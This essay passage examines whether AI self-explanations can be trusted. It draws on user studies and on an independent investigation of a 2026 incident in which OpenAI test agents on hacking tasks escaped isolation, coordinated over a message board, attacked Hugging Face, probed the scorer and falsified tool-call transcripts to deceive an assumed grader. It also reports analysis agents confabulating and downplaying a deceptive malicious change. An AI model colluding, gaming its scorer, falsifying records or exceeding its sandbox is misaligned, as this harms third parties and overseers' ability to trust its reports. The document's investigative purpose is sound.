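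Neowin suggests that the model learned the name from ChatGPT output in its training data, and Beyer also took the result as a hint about what the data contained, but neither tested this. Neowin also mentions that Google's Gemini-Pro had identified itself as Wenxin, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, when users asked in Chinese. Users could expose that false answer by asking in another language.

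A developer can easily make this kind of answer consistent by putting the model's name in the system prompt. The model would then probably give the right name eight times out of eight, but it would be reading the name from its context.

### What people do when a chatbot contradicts itself

People also come across conflicting answers without setting out to test anything. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) collects examples from students' ChatGPT logs. In one, ChatGPT apologised for any confusion and said the correct answer was "b) Mac", contradicting an earlier reply. In another, it apologised and agreed with a student that the correct answers were b and c. Students often noticed such errors and wrote back to express frustration or get the answer fixed.

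Several of the apologies contained a brief self-explanation, such as "I made an error in the calculation." This identifies where the mistake was, but not what caused it. ChatGPT could have written it after any wrong calculation, so the student would probably have learned very little by regenerating it.

In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), one student describes a model that jumped "from pin number to pin number contradicting itself constantly". Another says a model sometimes got stuck in a loop without finding the right solution. Both students could see that something was wrong, but getting more answers from the same model didn't lead them to the right one.

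Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied how contradictions affect people's trust. They first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions while thinking aloud. Participants treated contradictions as a sign that ChatGPT was unreliable. One said they trusted it less because it answered simple questions inconsistently.

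The researchers then ran an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers prepared Theta's answers in advance so they could control whether each was correct and whether it came with an explanation or links to sources. "Explanation" here means details that support the answer, not an account of how the model reached it.

Explanations made people rely more on Theta's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. But people relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself than when the explanation was consistent or there was none. Sources also reduced reliance on wrong answers.

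The evidence about contradictions is limited, because only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained any. The researchers used contradictions that the models had produced naturally, so those three questions may have differed from the others in other ways. Each contradiction was also within a single reply, where a careful reader could find it. Someone who reads only one reply can't notice that the chatbot gave a different cause in another.

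When Theta gave an explanation, sources or both, participants were more confident in their answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. If people respond the same way to a chatbot's explanations of itself, a fluent account of a mistake will discourage them from making the checks that could expose it.

### More confidence than accuracy

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested whether people understand a model better after reading its explanations. They showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and asked them to predict how GPT-4 would answer a related question. The volunteers then read GPT-4's explanation of its original answer and predicted again. They rated their confidence in each prediction from 1 to 5.

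Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. The table shows the results for each way of producing the related question, with 100 questions per row.

| Related question | Correct without the explanation | Correct with the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Adds relevant facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaces a key term | 76% | 80% |
| Reverses an assumption | 36% | 40% |
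| Changes a quantity word, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |

Across the 700 questions, the explanations added about 15 correct predictions, a gain small enough that it could be due to chance. When a question reversed an assumption, the volunteers did worse than they would have by guessing, even with the explanation. Some of the volunteers' extra confidence may have come from seeing the question a second time, since the explanation always came with the second attempt.

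The volunteers' written comments suggest that they did better when an explanation stated a rule that also applied to the new question. But a persuasive detail could lead them to change a correct prediction to a wrong one. For example, one volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

Hong and Roth also gave the task to two language models, which gained far more from the explanations than people did. Averaged over explanations from three models, accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for the weaker predictor and 15 for the stronger one. The models could decline to make a prediction, so some of that gain may reflect more willingness to guess. On the questions that people also answered, a model's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time.

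This limits what we can conclude from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, where all the predictors were models. An explanation may contain useful information that a language model can extract but a customer can't. The human study was small and used an old model, so the gap may differ for current chatbots. But the shop's owner shouldn't assume the chatbot's explanation is right just because they feel they understand the chatbot.

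### Investigating agents without questioning them

Professional investigators who have a record of what a model did need to rely much less on what it says about itself. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices trying to establish what the agents had done and why. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates the risks of AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

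The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag as proof. Many of the tasks were impossible. Agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages and used it to look for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

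The investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers but describe no interviews with the agents. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had deactivated, encrypted and withdrawn from research after the attack. The investigators therefore couldn't use any of the five checks on that model. They couldn't ask it for an explanation, or send it the text an agent had read just before joining the attack to see how often it would join again.

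They relied instead on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked, and on a copy of 1.2 million entries from the message board. Reasoning written before an action is better evidence than an explanation written afterwards, because it can't be an attempt to explain an outcome that hasn't happened yet, and because the model reads it when choosing what to do next. But it can still leave out something that influenced the choice.

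Wijk and colleagues had a language model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. It found 97 were interested in the program that would score their work, and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The main motive was learning about the scorer for about 60% of the agents, and finding solutions or records for about 30%. This changed the account in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, which had described the goal as stealing test solutions. Wijk and colleagues say the two motives were often hard to separate and that they didn't have time to check the classifications in detail.

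Many agents also had no clear idea of how the attack would help them, and joined in the hope of finding something interesting. If someone had asked them afterwards why they joined, they might have given a more definite reason than they had at the time.

Two agents show why even honest answers might have been wrong. The agent that started the main message board apparently believed that many others had discovered the method at the same time, and didn't fully realise that its own messages had inspired them. It would probably have given the same mistaken account however often anyone asked. Another agent lost part of its history when the system restarted it from an earlier point, and then found messages on the board that it had written but didn't remember sending. If asked why it had sent them, it could only have worked out a reason from the messages, as any other reader could.

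### Transcripts that the agents had altered

The transcripts weren't completely reliable either. The agents wrongly believed that OpenAI used an automated scorer to read their transcripts and check whether they had obtained the flag legitimately, so they developed ways to falsify the record.

The falsification affected tool calls, the commands that an agent sends to the computer. In the early techniques, a hidden background process added false text to a command's output. Later techniques could replace the output completely or run a different command from the one in the transcript. In one test, an agent ran a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST".

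The investigators found clear evidence of falsified tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the falsified calls they found were small, obvious tests. But their search missed some known cases, so the true share is probably somewhat higher, and they couldn't rule out more subtle falsification. They saw no sign that agents had managed to change earlier entries in these transcripts, although many had tried.

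Even a small amount of falsification matters when checking an agent's explanation. Suppose an agent says it deleted a file because a command's output listed the file as a duplicate. An engineer who finds that output in the transcript would normally accept this part of the explanation. If the agent had falsified the output, the explanation and the transcript would agree, but both would be false. Rerunning the task from the saved text would repeat the problem, since the model would read the same false output. The engineer would need a record the agent couldn't change, such as a log kept on a separate machine.

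### Checking the model that read the transcripts

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators couldn't read them all. They had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits, and these agents wrote well over a thousand pages. About 5% of the agents under investigation were also based on GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and colleagues say they didn't catch the model lying, but aren't confident they would have noticed if it had lied.

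Investigators caught the analysis agents making mistakes. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another reported "confabulated differences" between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about.

In one case, a second opinion was even more lenient than the first. An agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, and had given the change a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent that wrote this up didn't make clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive, which the investigators considered substantially misleading. When they asked another analysis agent to review the behaviour, it said the first may have overstated the concern, partly because the attacker had approval from the message board, that is, from other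 agents. The investigators could tell that both analyses were too lenient only because they had the underlying facts.

The wording of a question also affected the results, as it does with self-explanations. When the investigators searched all the transcripts for agents with a clear interest in tampering with them, the model counted at least 20%. Earlier searches used looser criteria, which also covered some other ways of tampering with the scoring, and found around 50%.

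The investigators' most convincing checks compared the analysis with something they could verify. To find out whether they had nearly all the relevant transcripts, they picked 100 messages from the board at random and had an analysis agent search for the action that posted each one. It found the exact action for 93 messages, identified the likely agent for another six, and could not identify an author for the remaining one. The investigators concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board.

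The investigators used a similar check on their estimates of when each action took place. Some transcripts contained the actual time at certain points, for example because an agent had checked the computer's clock. They hid one known time, estimated it from the others, and compared the estimate with the real time. In about 139,000 such tests, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the real time. The tests mostly covered periods with many known times, and estimates elsewhere could be wrong by hours.

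New evidence also helped the investigators correct errors they might have missed by further analyzing the old evidence. On their first two visits, they had at most about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. These covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. The investigators received the larger collection on their third visit, and only then learned that agents had successfully falsified tool calls. They also learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of a project, was the name of an agent.

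METR has proposed letting outside investigators run every model involved in a serious incident and try to reproduce its behaviour in similar situations. According to The Decoder, it also wants them to have complete transcripts or working copies of the environment, interview staff, and search the training data. For deeper investigations, METR suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. This would be a counterfactual test of how the model came to behave as it did, and would cost far more than changing a sentence in a prompt.

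OpenAI had a good reason to shut down a model that had just helped attack another company, but the shutdown prevented the most direct tests of why the attack had happened. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive and asked for the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates accidents. A company could meet both needs by keeping the model on an isolated system where only investigators can run it. They could then rerun an agent's decision to join the attack with the messages about the scorer removed.
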